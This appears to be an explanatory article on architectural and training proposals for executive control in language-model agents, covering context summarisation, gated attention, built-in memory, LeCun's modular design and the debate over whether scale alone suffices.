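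This improved results on two sets of programming tasks, and training the summaries made them more detailed. But the gains didn't consistently carry over to work in a single context window without summaries. Part of what the model had learned was how to work with that harness, rather than a general ability to stay on task.

Credit assignment is harder here because a bad summary may not cause problems until a hundred steps later. Training is also difficult because, as *FoldAct* (2025) points out, each change in how the model writes summaries changes the text it later acts on. The paper's method trains summaries and actions separately, and penalises the model when it acts differently with a summary than it would with the full history.

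Two other methods teach a model to condense parts of its history as it works. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) used reinforcement learning, and its agents matched or beat agents with larger context windows on programming and research tasks. *AgentFold* (2025) instead used examples to train a 30-billion-parameter model, which then outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 as a web agent. Both methods also introduced a new way of organising the context, so training may account for only part of the gain.

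### A gate on attention

A more extensive change would be to add a part devoted to control to the model's architecture. Patel told Dolan that his group has begun exploring how to build executive control into current models, but he did not describe a design.

A gate is one way to turn the soft constraint of self-attention into a hard one. Softmax always gives distracting tokens some weight, so enough of them can outweigh an instruction. A gate would multiply each token's contribution by a separate number between 0 and 1. Distracting tokens with a gate value of 0 would have no effect, however many there were.

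Gates for attention already exist in another form. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, published in 2025 by researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, adds gates that scale the output of self-attention. The gates improved the models' performance and greatly reduced the attention that went to the first token. But a model learns to set these gates by predicting text, whereas in Patel's idea the current goal would control the gates.

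Deciding what the gate should block is harder. When a customer asks for a delivery date, the email agent mustn't ignore the request, because it has to explain politely that it can't promise one. The gate would have to block the promise but let the request through. This is easier in the Stroop test, where the meaning of the word is never needed.

To show that a gate provides control, researchers could train two models on the same data, one with the gate and one without, and test both on long mismatched lists without letting them use code or written reasoning. The gated model should do better on the mismatched lists and on other kinds of conflict that neither model has practised, but about equally well on neutral lists. If fixing the gate open then brought back the habitual answers, that would be strong evidence that the gate was responsible for the improvement.

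### Memory built into the model

Rob Dearborn proposed in December 2025 to build memory into models from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. His example was RETRO, a model that DeepMind described in 2021. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches a database for passages similar to each chunk, which some of its layers can use to predict what comes next. With 7.5 billion parameters, it performed about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a standard test of text prediction.

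RETRO shows that a model can learn to use an outside store as part of its basic training. However, its database contained documents, and an agent would need a growing store of its own past work. Ordinary text gives a model little practice at using such a store, so developers would probably need to train it on long records of work. Searching by similarity could also retrieve an outdated plan, because it looks much like the current one.

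Park argues for a memory of events modelled on the hippocampus but has not built one. In the human hippocampus, each event activates only a small set of neurons, which keeps memories of similar events separate. Because these neurons are connected to one another, a partial reminder can bring back the whole memory.

The email agent could use both properties. Suppose two customers called Smith are waiting for sofas, and the manager has allowed a delivery promise to one of them, who is moving house. The agent would have to keep the two cases separate, and when the move is mentioned, it should recall both the exception and the customer it applied to. A search for "Smith, sofa, delivery" might return either case.

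To test either kind of memory fairly, researchers could give the agent a rule once, replace it a day later, and ask the agent to apply the latest version after its context has filled several times. The same model should fail with its memory switched off. With its memory on, it should also do better than a similar model that keeps notes in a file, because otherwise the new memory adds nothing that the harness doesn't already provide.

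### A module that sets the goal

The most ambitious proposal is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which divides an intelligent system into six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of different actions, and a cost module scores those results. An actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

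In zxsimon's farm game, for example, the configurator would change the cost module as soon as the goal changed. A farm that could no longer be ready in time would score badly, and the actor would stop building it. The Claude Haiku model identified its mistake but had no separate component that would use this information to change its choice.

Researchers have built parts of the design. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned mainly from video. Robot arms using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects, with success rates of 65% to 80%, according to Meta. But people supplied a series of intermediate goals for these tasks as images. In LeCun's design the configurator would choose such goals, but his paper left open how it would learn to divide a complex task into smaller ones.

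To show that a configurator works, researchers would have to show that the system chooses those intermediate goals itself, including for tasks unlike the ones it trained on. It should also do better than the same system with a fixed configurator, especially when the goal changes partway through.

### Will scale be enough?

The alternative is to keep the current design and add more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, in the expectation that executive control will emerge without a module designed for it. Patel calls this the wager behind scaling and connects it with "the bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human ideas about how thinking works.

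The best evidence that changes to training and to the model itself help is how much models have improved between generations. Newer models complete much longer tasks, repeat failed actions less often and run a simulated shop more profitably. They have apparently done this without a separate controller, so fixing some of the early failures didn't require one.

But new models differ from old ones in many ways, including size, training data, reinforcement learning and possibly architecture. Developers seldom disclose enough to separate the effects of these changes. The improvement therefore shows that their overall approach has worked so far, but not that size alone was responsible or that the same approach will fix the remaining weaknesses.

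Some abilities may appear to get worse as models improve. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because the few that remained were harder to find. It would still be the better choice. If neither model made any correct answers wrong while checking, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers would still contain errors, compared with 5% of the strongest model's.

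Patel responds to the case for scale by arguing that more training would produce control specific to the tasks practised. Some results support him. Training with *CompactionRL* didn't reliably help without summaries, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning for web search made a model worse at following instructions.

Other training has carried over to new tasks better than Patel's reply suggests. Agents trained to keep to a budget also kept to one on a new benchmark, and practising recovery helped agents on unfamiliar websites. In both cases, though, the new tasks resembled the training tasks, either in how the agent acted or in the kind of work it did.

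A more decisive experiment would train models on many kinds of conflict between habit and instruction but leave out one kind. If models got steadily better at that kind as they practised more of the others, that would support the case for scale. If models of every size improved only at the kinds they had practised, developers would have to train each kind of control separately or find an architecture that provides it.
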